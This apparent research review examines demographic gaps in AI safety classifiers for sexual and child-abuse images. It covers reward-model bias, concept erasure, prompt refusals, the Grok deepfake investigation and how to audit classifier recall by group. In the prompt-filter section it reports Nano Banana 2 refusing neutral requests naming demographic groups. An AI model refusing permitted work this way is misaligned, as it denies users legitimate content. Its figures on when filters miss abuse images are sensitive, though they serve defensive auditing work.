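The share of images a classifier flags depends on how often the generator makes sexual images, the classifier's recall and its false positive rate. A researcher who only counts flags doesn't know any of these three quantities. Suppose a classifier flags 9.9% of generated images of women and 3.7% of those of men. If its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1% for both, the generator makes sexual images 10% of the time for women and 3% for men. But with the same recall, the counts would also be the same if the generator made sexual images 3% of the time for both and the classifier wrongly flagged 7.4% of the harmless images of women and 1% of those of men. Reducing the disparity would require improving the generator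 in the first case and the classifier in the second.

Low recall can mislead in the opposite direction. If a generator sexualises two groups equally often but the classifier misses more of the sexual images of one, that group will seem to be sexualised less often.

Garcia and colleagues had trouble separating the generator's bias from the classifier's in their study of Stable Diffusion and its safety checker. Separating them requires either people to label the images or a measure of sexualisation that does not depend on the classifier.

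### Measuring exposed skin

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a second measure of this kind to study reward models, which score how good a generated image is, often by predicting which images people will prefer. Developers use these scores to filter training images, fine-tune generators and choose the best of several outputs. The researchers generated full-body pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. They then adjusted each picture to raise its reward score and compared the two versions.

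They ran Freepik's NSFW classifier on both versions and counted any rating other than "neutral" as NSFW. They also calculated a skin-exposure ratio, which is the area of visible body skin divided by the combined area of body skin, face, clothing and hair. Facial skin counts only in the denominator, because otherwise every close-up portrait would have a high ratio.

The reward model PickScore had the largest effect. Raising its score increased the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

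Comparing each picture with its earlier version removes much of the ambiguity. If the classifier wrongly flagged a fixed share of harmless pictures of women, it would do so before and after the adjustment. By the equation above, the change in the flag rate is the change in s times the difference between recall and the false positive rate, so a higher false positive rate for women would make their increase look smaller. Lower recall for men could still produce a gap, and so could an adjustment that made women's faces more likely to trigger false positives. Neither would affect the skin-exposure ratio, so PickScore probably pushes generators towards showing women in less clothing.

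The ratio doesn't distinguish a swimmer at a pool from someone undressed in a bedroom, and the software that detects skin may work better on some skin tones than on others. Abdel Magid and colleagues' prompts named six racial groups, but their main results on sexualisation compare only women and men.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence on this point. The researchers generated 26,400 portraits with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, varying the person's race (Asian, Black or white), gender and described traits, such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". An NSFW detector flagged images of women more often than images of men for both versions. However, the researchers counted the detector's "sexy", "porn" and "hentai" categories as NSFW, while Leu and colleagues' audit did not count "sexy" for NSFW-CNN, a model with the same categories. A bare-shouldered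 portrait could therefore count as NSFW in one study but not in the other.

Doh and colleagues acknowledge that NSFW detectors tend to flag women more. They also noticed more exposed skin on women's necks, shoulders and chests in the pictures, whatever trait the prompt mentioned. This supports the view that the generator is partly responsible. But they did not report counts, so it is unclear how much of the difference in flags the exposed skin explains.

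### What human raters saw

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, asked 60 women and non-binary social media users in the UK to rate generated images. Three participants rated each of 1,200 images on a six-point scale from safe for work to NSFW. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a generator whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work pictures. About 22% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.57 out of 1.

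The study's gender results may be reversed. Dinkar and colleagues write that images of women from neutral prompts received lower NSFW ratings than several other groups of images. But the statistics package they used subtracts the first group's average from the second's, and they seem to have read the differences the other way round. Their reading also produces the odd finding that images of women described in flattering terms looked more exaggeratedly ugly than images from neutral prompts. With the signs reversed, they would look less so, as expected.

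Some comparisons hold regardless of the signs of the differences. The average rating for images of men from flattering prompts differed by 0.62 points from that for images of women from neutral prompts, and by 0.58 points, in the same direction, from that for images of men from neutral prompts. So the average ratings for images of women and men from neutral prompts were about 0.05 points apart. The same method gives a difference of about 0.02 points between women and men for unflattering prompts.

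For these two kinds of prompt, human raters in Dinkar and colleagues' study saw almost no difference in how sexual the images of women and men were. Doh and colleagues' detector flagged more women in images from a smaller model in the same family, so part of that gap may come from the detector. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different prompts and Dinkar and colleagues were studying beauty standards, not testing a classifier. A direct test would compare human ratings and classifier scores for the same images.

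Human raters can also find generator bias that no NSFW classifier would reveal. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) studied whether generators depict Black girls as more grown-up than white girls of the same stated age. They recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by race and gender, and collected six sets of ratings for each image. Raters judged Black girls to be up to 2.2 years older than white girls in images from Meta's generator, and up to 3.5 years older in images from Playground. They also rated the Black girls' clothing as more revealing. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX showed no such consistent pattern.

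Age differences were largest for subjects meant to be 18. For subjects meant to be 14, the difference in images from Meta's generator was 1.2 years.

Such a generator could cause a detection gap even if the filter treated every face alike. If the generator makes Black girls look older, an accurate age estimator will classify fewer of them as under 18. The proxy method would then miss more abusive images of them.

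However, raters may be biased too. Castleman and Korolova cite research showing that people tend to overestimate the ages of Black children, and acknowledge that this may have affected their results. Human labels can separate a generator's bias from a classifier's, but they can't remove the raters' own bias. The variation between the four generators is some evidence that raters' bias isn't the whole explanation, since it should have produced the same pattern in the images from all four.

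### Images that people chose to share

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed more than 40 million images that users had posted on CivitAI, a site for sharing image generators and their output. They ran software that estimates age and gender on about 0.1% of the images and detected 29,073 people, with more than six female subjects for every male one. The studies described so far used prompts that researchers wrote.

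| | Female subjects | Male subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimated age | 23.7 years | 31.2 years |
| Standard deviation of estimated age | 5.1 years | 9.1 years |
| Share of images rated above the site's "safe for all ages" level | 85.4% | 73.7% |

CivitAI assigns its ratings with Amazon's image-analysis service, other NSFW classifiers and some human review. Wagner and Cetinic warn that NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often, citing the audit by Leu and colleagues.

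That audit also allows a rough estimate of this bias's effect. Suppose CivitAI's tools caught every unsafe image and had the same false positive rates as CLIP-classifier had on web photographs (18.5% for women and 0.7% for men). The true share of unsafe images would then be about 82.1% for women and 73.5% for men, and the gap would shrink from 11.8 points to 8.6. To account for the whole gap, the tools would have to wrongly flag about 45% of the safe images of women and none of those of men. Classifier bias therefore probably explains some of the gap, but not all.

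Wagner and Cetinic also report evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. People who upload models to CivitAI choose their own tags, and 21% of the models tagged "woman" were also tagged "sexy", compared with about 1% of those tagged "man". The researchers also prompted each of the ten most downloaded stand-alone models for a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, with no further description. In this small sample, the women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes.

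The shared images reflect what users wanted as well as what the generators tend to produce. An image of a nude woman made at a user's request adds to the count, but it is not evidence that the generator sexualises women unprompted.

The age estimates are less certain than their decimal places imply. The average estimated age of the female subjects was between 18 and 24, so an error of a few years could change whether many of them count as children or adults. Some of the pictures were also partly cartoonish, which makes age harder to judge.

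Software that assigns people to groups can be badly wrong about generated faces. Doh and colleagues tested three gender classifiers on their portraits. In the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images whose prompts mentioned no trait, one classifier, DeepFace, got the gender right for only 32.5% of Black women, compared with 56% of white women and 99.5% of Black men. A study that relied on these labels would count most of the Black women as men.

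*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models with prompts that did not mention race, and used DeepFace to label the race of the people in the images. In the sexual images, DeepFace labelled 41.1% of the people as white and 7.9% as Black. Black people made up only 12.4% of the people across all the images, so their low share of the sexual images is not evidence that the models protect them. A test set built this way would have few sexual images of Black people, so any estimate of a filter's recall for that group would be imprecise.

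In the same study, Hive's moderation software flagged images from requests for nude women about 2.3 times as often as images from requests for nude men. The generators often cropped the men at the waist, so 54% of the male images showed no genitals, compared with 18% of the female images. If the software had flagged only images with visible genitals, this difference alone would have produced a ratio of about 1.8. The rest of the gap might come from the software missing some nude images of men, or from rules that count a bare chest as nudity only for women.

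### How training-data filters change who is in the data

Developers also filter images before training a generator. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) studied a quality filter for DataComp, a large collection of captioned web images. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and keeps the best-matching 30%. It is meant to remove badly captioned images, not sexual ones.

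The filter still removed a larger share of the images of women than of men. The researchers used Amazon's software to label about 11,000 images that each contained one face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. A second labelling method, based on CLIP, showed a smaller shift in the same direction, with 28% of the images of men passing the filter, compared with 25% of the images of women.

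The filter kept fewer images of older women than of older men, but more images of girls and young women than of boys and young men. It also removed more images whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people. Among the racial groups, it kept images labelled as Black most often and images labelled as Asian least often.

These results do not show how a safety filter would affect each group, because Hong and colleagues did not measure the effect of DataComp's NSFW filter by group. That filter ran before the quality filter, and many images from sexually explicit websites passed both. A dataset can therefore lose ordinary pictures of some groups while keeping sexual material the safety filter was supposed to remove.

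Reward models can also shift the racial mix of people in generated images when developers use them to select outputs. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, generally gave the highest scores to images of white people. When the team optimized images for higher scores, using prompts that did not mention race, software reclassified as white most of the people it had first classified as non-white (89% with HPS and 76% with ImageReward). The software used CLIP to classify race, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so shared errors may have inflated the HPS figure. Even so, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring images could unintentionally reduce the share of non-white people.

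### Removing sexual content from a trained generator

Another approach is to alter a finished generator so that it no longer produces nudity. Researchers call this concept erasure or machine unlearning. If it works, the output filter has fewer nude images to block.

Concept erasure may not work equally well for everyone. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compares several methods and reports that nearly all of them reduced female nudity more than male nudity. The researchers traced this to what the generator associates with nudity. When they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity without naming a gender, almost all of the 60 images showed female bodies. A method that removes these associations will therefore mostly remove female nudity.

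Women appear in more of the nude images before the generator is altered, so a larger reduction for them is partly desirable. But the altered generator may still produce nude images of men, which the output filter would have to catch. If the researchers' nudity detector misses more images of men than of women, more nude images of men remain than they counted.

Training an image generator not to produce sexual content can also change its harmless images. Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024), in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, found that some methods made existing biases up to six times as large. They attribute this to bias in the generated images that developers use to retrain the model. Developers can fix this, and the paper proposes searching for a mix of training images that balances safety and fairness. The sixfold figure is hard to interpret without the starting point, because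 an imbalance that grows from 1 point to 6 matters much less than one that grows from 10 points to 60.

### Prompt filters and refusals

A filter can also block a request before anyone sees an image. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls it "censorship bias" when safety filters suppress or alter content for certain identities or cultural markers.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, includes a large difference of this sort. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests overall:

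| Topic of the prompt | Requests with no image from Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|
| Race | 44.0% |
| Religion | 29.9% |
| Profession | 19.0% |

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned an image for all but 0.3% of requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some neutral prompts, such as a request to show the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. The researchers tried four such prompts three times each and never got an image. They concluded that the refusals were triggered by combining a word for a demographic group with a request to describe that group.

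These refusals are over-blocking by topic. The percentages do not show whether Nano Banana 2 refuses requests about one racial group more often than another, and some of the refused prompts may have invited offensive stereotypes. It is also unclear whether a prompt filter, the generator or an output filter caused the refusals.

Refusals also complicate comparisons between generators. Researchers can examine only the images a generator returns, so one that refuses the riskiest requests may appear less biased than one that answers them all. IMPLICIT-Bench notes that its average bias score for Nano Banana 2 is based on a different set of prompts because of refusals.

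Castleman and Korolova tested whether Meta's image generator refused inappropriate requests for images of girls equally often across racial groups. The generator refused less often when the girls were Black than when they were white or Asian, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The test was too small to rule out a serious gap. The researchers made as few as 15 attempts per prompt because they feared Meta would block their access. With 15 attempts for each of two groups, even a difference of 15 refusals to 11 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Meta could run the same test thousands of times on its own system.

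Makers of image generators could also report how often their output filters catch forbidden images of each demographic group. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives only overall results. The company does report recall by race, but for its abuse classifier on past cases, not for the output of ChatGPT Images.

Even the 685 rule-breaking images from the system card's standard-mode test could be enough to detect a large gap. If 80 of them showed Black people and the filter caught 87% of those, the margin of error would be about 7 points. A gap of more than 20 points, like the one OpenAI found in its abuse classifier, would be clearly visible.

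## What a detection gap means in use and what can narrow it

The harm from a detection gap depends on more than the classifier. For an image generator, the number of abusive images of a group that reach users is:

images that get through = attempts × share of attempts that produce an abusive image × share of those images that every filter misses

On a platform where people upload finished images, the middle term drops out.

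A filter's miss rate alone can therefore be a poor guide to harm. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the filters missed 3.9% of forbidden images in the standard mode and 12.5% in the thinking mode. But the thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images, so the share of attempts that got through was almost the same, at about 9 in 1,000 and 8 in 1,000. Similarly, a group with a low miss rate may have more missed images than a group with a high one if people target it much more often.

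### Whom AI-made abuse images depict

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Girls appeared in 97% of the images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex. Videos made up 3,443 of the total, up from 13 the year before. OpenAI has not yet tested its abuse classifier on video, so its recall figures do not cover this material.

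The number of still images is rising too. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images with a recorded age and gender. Most images showed girls and children aged 7 to 13, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), and some showed children under two, according to the IWF's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

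These headline figures cover sex and age but not race, so they can't show how often people make abuse images of Black children or how many of those images a classifier with OpenAI's miss rate would let through.

A rough calculation is possible for sex. Suppose a filter misses 10% of abuse images of girls and 40% of those of boys, and 97 of every 100 images show girls. Out of every 100 images, it would miss 9.7 of girls and 1.2 of boys. An image of a boy would be four times as likely to be missed, yet girls would appear in 89% of the missed images. Raising the detection rate for boys to match the rate for girls would be fairer to boys, but it would not help most of the children in the missed images.

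The foundation's figures count the images its analysts found, which may differ from the images people tried to make. Its report says that a substantial proportion of AI-generated abuse material is on private devices and encrypted networks, where the foundation cannot see it. It also says that offenders mostly use open-source models on their own computers, where no company checks the output. A gap in a commercial generator's filter does not affect those images, but a gap in a platform's upload classifier does if someone later shares them there.

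Each missed image can do lasting damage. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. Offenders also use existing abuse images to generate new ones of the same child, so a missed image can be used to make more.

### Blocking an image and stopping an account

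What a detection gap means depends greatly on how a company uses a flag. The company can block one image or act against the account that uploaded it. OpenAI tells developers they can use its moderation results in either way, or to send a request for review.

Suppose someone uploads three abuse images tagged as Black, and OpenAI's classifier misses each one with a probability of 38.7%. If its errors are independent, it misses all three 5.8% of the time (0.387³) and flags at least one 94.2% of the time. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one flag in n uploads is 1 − mⁿ, where m is the miss rate.

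| Abusive uploads by one account | Chance of at least one flag, images tagged as Black | Chance of at least one flag, other racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3% | 84.5–90.3% |
| 2 | 85.0% | 97.6–99.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 99.6–99.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | Over 99.9% |

After three uploads, a gap of 23 to 29 points shrinks to less than 6. If the company then checks the account's other uploads, it may also find the images the classifier missed. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange warning signs of child sexual exploitation, so a flag on one platform may help another.

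Images can still spread before the classifier first flags one. If every offender keeps uploading until that happens, the classifier will miss an average of 63 images per 100 offenders when the images are tagged as Black, and 11 to 18 when they are tagged with another group. Banned users may also return under new names, which OpenAI says some try to do.

Acting on accounts also makes false alarms more serious. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, a parent who uploads 50 harmless family photographs has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. A company that banned people automatically would punish many innocent parents, especially in groups with a higher false positive rate. Graduated penalties limit the damage. OpenAI's new ChatGPT warnings for attempts to find abusive material come with a 24-hour pause, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure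 or a report to the authorities.

Repeated attempts make an upload classifier more likely to identify an offender, but they also make an output filter on an image generator more likely to let an abusive image through. By the time the filter flags the second image, the user may already have the first. If a filter had the same recall as OpenAI's abuse classifier and a generator made three abusive images, the chance that at least one would get through would be 77% for images tagged as Black and 26% to 40% for the other groups.

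### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the regulator as concerned about reports that people had used Grok to create and share undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. X responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

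Punishing users may deter later attempts, but it can't undo the images Grok has already made. xAI also pledged to improve its safeguards, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the platform still hosted explicit generated images. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says the reports that prompted the investigation involved both adults and minors.

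The incident isn't evidence of a detection gap, because safeguards that are weak for everyone would also let through mostly images of women and girls if those are what users request. Equal recall would have done little to protect them if recall was low for every group.

### When several checks miss the same images

The account figures above are optimistic because they assume the classifier's errors are independent. Three abuse images uploaded by one person may well show the same child in the same badly lit room. If the classifier misses one, it will probably miss the others.

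Suppose the classifier misses 90% of the images from a quarter of the accounts that share abuse images tagged as Black. If the overall miss rate is still 38.7%, the classifier misses 21.6% of the images from the other accounts. The chance of at least one flag in three uploads is then 81%, compared with 94.2% if the miss rate were the same for every account. In the extreme case, where the classifier catches either all of an account's images or none, that chance is 61.3% however many images the account uploads.

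Different layers can also miss the same images. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, the image check missed 87 of 685 forbidden images. The prompt check caught 60 of those 87, or 69%, compared with 78% of the images that the image check had caught. If the two checks' errors had been independent, about 20 images would have passed both checks, but 27 did. In the thinking mode, about 56 would have passed both, and 58 did.

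That is fairly little overlap, and the difference in the standard mode is small enough that it might be chance. Two image classifiers trained on similar abuse images would probably overlap much more than a prompt check and an image check do. Two classifiers that each had 61.3% recall for images tagged as Black would together catch 85% of those images if their errors were independent, but only 61.3% if they missed exactly the same ones.

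A prompt check can also reduce a gap without closing it. Suppose it caught 69% of the abuse images that the image check missed in each group. Miss rates of 38.7% and 9.7% would fall to 12% and 3%. The gap would shrink from 29 percentage points to 9, but abuse images of the worse-protected group would still be four times as likely to get through.

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that platforms have relied on the same few classifiers. An image that one of these misses on one platform will probably pass on every other platform that uses the same model and a similar threshold. The image may also be left off the hash lists that would have caught later copies.

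### How live systems hide their own gap

A company that reviews only flagged images rarely sees the ones its classifier misses, and retraining on the flagged images can preserve the gap. Suppose users upload 1,000 new abuse images, 100 of which show Black children. A classifier with 61.3% recall for those images and 87% for the rest would find about 61 and 783. If the company adds everything it found to its training data, only 7.3% of the new examples will show Black children, instead of 10%. The model could also learn most from the 39 missing images, because it got them wrong.

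Better sampling can help narrow the gap. OpenAI says it trains its general moderation model with "active learning", in which a developer chooses the most useful examples for experts to label, often those the model is least certain about. This can add abuse images that score just below the threshold to the training data, but is less likely to add those the model confidently rates as harmless.

A search of training data that starts from classifier scores has the same weakness. For example, someone who ran LAION's NSFW classifier over its dataset and checked only the highest-scoring images would miss more abuse of any group that the classifier scored lower. They could then underestimate both how much abuse the dataset contains and how often it involves that group.

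Reports from victims can identify images without relying on a classifier. Report Remove, a UK service for under-18s, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered images of them to look explicit, according to InternetUA. It received 397 in all of 2025. But a child has to know about the image and be able to report it, so reporting can't help babies, and it may reveal little about groups whose children are less likely to know of the service.

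### Changing the threshold

The quickest remedy is to lower the threshold for everyone. The cost is more false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for every group, and the classifier starts with an invented false positive rate of 0.1%. This is what it would take to raise recall for images tagged as Black to 84.5%, the current figure for the next-lowest group:

| Policy | Recall, images tagged as Black | Recall, other groups | False positive rate, images of Black children | False positive rate, other images |
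|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 61.3% | 84.5–90.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 84.5% | 95.9–97.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Lower threshold for images of Black children only | 84.5% | 84.5–90.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold for everyone would help every group and cut the gap by more than half. It would also raise the number of false alarms from 1,000 to about 9,000 per million harmless images.

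A company that switches to a more precise classifier could make a smaller change without adding to its reviewers' workload. If the new classifier found as much abuse with about half as many flags, as OpenAI estimates for its own, the company could lower the threshold until the number of flags returned to its previous level. On the same assumptions, doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% would raise recall to about 69% for images tagged as Black and by 3 to 5 points for the other groups. Using some of the saved review time to check more flags would find more abused children, though companies will be tempted to use all of it to cut costs.

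A separate threshold for images of Black children would not add false alarms for everyone else, but the classifier would flag Black families' innocent pictures nine times as often as before. A separate threshold is easier to defend if the model gives lower scores to all pictures of Black children, as in the invented group C, because the change would then bring their false positive rate closer to that of other groups.

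The company would also have to guess the race of the child in every picture. These guesses can be badly wrong, and may be impossible when no face is visible. If the software correctly identified the child's race in 80% of the abuse images of Black children, recall for that group would rise to about 80% instead of 84.5%. The remaining misses would be images of children whose race the software had misjudged. Many people would also object to a company inferring race from private photographs, even to protect children.

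### Changing the training data

If a shortage of abuse images of the worst-served group caused the gap, training the classifier on more of them could improve it without raising the false positive rate. This is the most promising long-term remedy because it could help the classifier better distinguish abusive images from harmless ones, which a new threshold cannot do.

Balancing the training data requires someone to find, verify and securely hold more pictures of real children being abused. The Internet Watch Foundation, which has legal permission to keep abuse images, says it has helped technology companies train safety tools for years. But a new source of images doesn't automatically improve the balance. A random sample of the AI-generated images the foundation found in 2025 would contain about 32 images of girls for every image of a boy.

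Synthetic data avoids the shortage and has worked for text. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model. It filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either the name of a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. The model's average score for detecting hateful content, which measures precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1. OpenAI says the examples also reduced bias to some degree, but the score covers hateful content overall and does not show how much any gap between groups narrowed.

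Developers can't simply copy this method for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI could write hateful sentences to train its model, but making a synthetic CSAM image is generally a crime. OpenAI notes that US law prevents companies from testing AI models with even simulated CSAM.

Developers could generate harmless training pictures, such as family photographs of toddlers at the beach, to reduce false alarms. But if those pictures showed mainly Black children, the model might learn to associate Black children with harmless images and give lower scores to images of their abuse. Developers would need to check recall afterwards, since false alarms could fall while misses rise.

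### Human review and refusing whole kinds of edit

A company can keep its threshold for automatic action and send pictures that score slightly below it to trained reviewers. This finds some of the abuse that a lower threshold would catch, without automatically blocking more harmless pictures.

Much of the burden falls on the reviewers. In the example with bell curves, if they examined everything between the current threshold and the lower one, they would see about 8,100 extra harmless pictures for every million harmless uploads. If those uploads came with 100 abuse images, 10 of them showing Black children, they would find roughly 10 more abuse images, two of them of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues write that child safety models help protect investigators from the mental health risks of viewing large amounts of traumatic material, and wider review reduces that protection. It also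 exposes more private family pictures to strangers.

Human review won't find abuse that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. It also doesn't remove human bias. If reviewers overestimate the ages of Black teenagers, they may dismiss abuse images that the classifier correctly flagged.

An image generator can also refuse a whole kind of edit, such as undressing or sexualising anyone in an uploaded photograph, whatever their apparent age. The system would then not need to estimate whether the person was 17 or 19, which even good age estimators often get wrong.

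The rule reduces harm even if the output filter still misses more abusive images for some groups than for others. If the rule stopped 90% of abusive attempts for every group, an output filter with miss rates of 38.7% and 9.7% would let through 3.9 and 1.0 images per 100 attempts that would otherwise have produced an abusive image. The ratio would stay at four to one, but the difference would fall from 29 images to about 3.

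The rule also blocks legitimate edits, including those by artists and by clothing retailers who want to show swimwear on a model who has agreed to it. Enforcing it requires a system that recognises forbidden requests, and that system can be biased too. Google's Nano Banana 2, for instance, refused some neutral requests that named a demographic group. A rule is less likely to cause that problem if it depends on the requested change to the picture, whoever is in it, than if it is triggered by words for race or gender.

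For generators, refusing these edits is probably the best first step, because an image that the output filter misses can't be taken back. Platforms that receive finished images don't have that option, but until better training data is available, they can lower their flagging thresholds as far as their reviewers can handle the extra flags and check an account's earlier uploads whenever a reviewer confirms abuse.

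## How to design an audit that can find a gap

A company that lowers its threshold or adds training data to narrow a detection gap can't tell whether the change worked unless it measures the gap before and after. An audit that can do this has seven steps:

1. Fix the use and the threshold.
2. Choose the groups to compare and the smallest gap that matters.
3. Build a test set with enough abusive and harmless images of each group.
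4. Label the people in the images by group.
5. Measure recall and the false positive rate for each group.
6. Calculate how uncertain each result is.
7. Repeat the audit after every change to the model or threshold.

Auditors should write down the whole plan before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick out a group that looks badly served by chance, or quietly drop one that really is badly served. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who describe statistical tools for testing medical image classifiers in *meval*, warn that choosing groups this way is closely related to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one looks significant.

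ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) is a formal standard for this kind of plan, written for testing demographic differences in face recognition and other biometric systems. It requires testers to state in advance which groups and error rates they will compare, how large a gap they are looking for, how many samples they need and how they will control for other factors. The standard excludes age estimation and does not cover abuse classifiers, so auditors can borrow only its method. It leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. ISO listed it for revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

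An audit should use the same threshold as the platform, since the size of a gap depends on it. If a company uses one model in two products with different thresholds, it needs a set of results for each. It can calculate both from a single run of the model if it keeps the score for every test image.

### Recall by group comes first

The audit's main result should be recall for each group at the deployed threshold, because that is the share of abuse images of the group that the platform would catch. The audit should also report each group's false positive rate, because a classifier that flagged every picture of one group would have perfect recall for that group but would also block all of its family photographs.

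Overall accuracy, the share of all images that a classifier labels correctly, can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose a test set has 9,000 harmless images and 1,000 abusive ones, of which 900 show group A and 100 show group B. If the classifier catches 90% of the abusive images showing group A but only 60% of those showing group B, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless images, its accuracy is 97.8%. Catching 90% for group B as well would close the 30-point gap but raise accuracy only to 98.1%.

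Calculating accuracy separately for each group can make things worse by making the less protected group look slightly better served. If half the test images of group A are abusive but only a tenth of those of group B are, the same recall and false positive rates as before give an accuracy of 94.5% for group A and 95.1% for group B. Group B is less protected, but its accuracy is higher because more of its images are harmless and therefore easy to classify correctly. Sutariya and Petersen found a milder case in a skin cancer classifier, whose accuracy differed significantly between groups mainly because the groups had different rates of cancer.

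Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen abusive image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can hide a gap in recall at the threshold in use. In the earlier example with bell curves, groups A and C both have an AUC of 99.1%, but at the same threshold the classifier catches 84.1% of the abusive images of group A and 65.5% of those of group C. Group B has the same recall as group C, almost 19 points below group A, but its AUC is 97.3%, less than 2 points below group A's.

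This happens with real models too. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model on chest X-rays and examined its "no finding" label, which means no visible disease. At the chosen threshold, the rate at which the model wrongly gave sick patients this label differed significantly between racial groups, but the differences in AUC were not significant. Each group's AUC is still worth reporting further down, because equal AUCs with unequal recall suggest that the classifier separates abusive from harmless images equally well in both groups but gives one group's images lower scores.

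### How many images an audit needs

Recall measured on a test set is an estimate. With n unrelated images and a recall of p, its 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for a recall of 61.3%, which Rodriguez and colleagues quote for abuse images tagged as Black, is about 9.5 points with 100 images and 3 points with 1,000. The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's recall. If both recalls have a margin of 3 points, the gap has a margin of about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)).

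Before collecting images, auditors can work out how many they need to have a good chance of detecting a gap of a given size. That chance is the test's statistical power, and 80% is a common target. With the usual 5% significance level, the requirement rises steeply as the gap gets smaller:

| True recall in the two groups | Abuse images needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 61.3% and 84.5% | About 60 |
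| 80% and 90% | About 200 |
| 80% and 85% | About 900 |

These numbers hold only if the images are unrelated, but abuse images often come in series. Suppose a test set of n images has m images of each child, and ρ measures how alike the classifier's results are for images of the same child, from 0 (no more alike than for different children) to 1 (it catches all of a child's images or none). The set then gives only as much precision as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated images. With ten images of each child and a ρ of 0.3, 1,000 images give the precision of about 270, and the margin for a recall of 61.3% grows from 3 points to almost 6. Adding images of new children is usually better than adding more images of the same ones. In their X-ray study, Sutariya and Petersen kept only one image per patient.

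The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable when errors are very rare or groups are small. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, one NSFW classifier flagged 1 of 1,048 images of darker-skinned people, and the formula gives a range for that rate that starts below zero. The Wilson score interval avoids this problem and gives 0.02% to 0.54%. Sutariya and Petersen use it, as does *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026).

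Comparing false positive rates takes far more images because the rates are so low. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, an auditor needs about 7,800 harmless images per group. Harmless images are much easier to get than harmful ones.

### Each added attribute multiplies the groups

A classifier could do well for girls overall and for darker-skinned children overall, but badly for darker-skinned girls under three. To find that out, an auditor has to fill every combination of gender, age and skin tone. With two genders, four age bands and 200 abuse images in each cell, the total depends on how finely the auditor divides skin tone:

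| Skin-tone groups | Cells | Abuse images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 broad bands | 24 | 4,800 |
| 6 Fitzpatrick types | 48 | 9,600 |
| 10 Monk shades | 80 | 16,000 |

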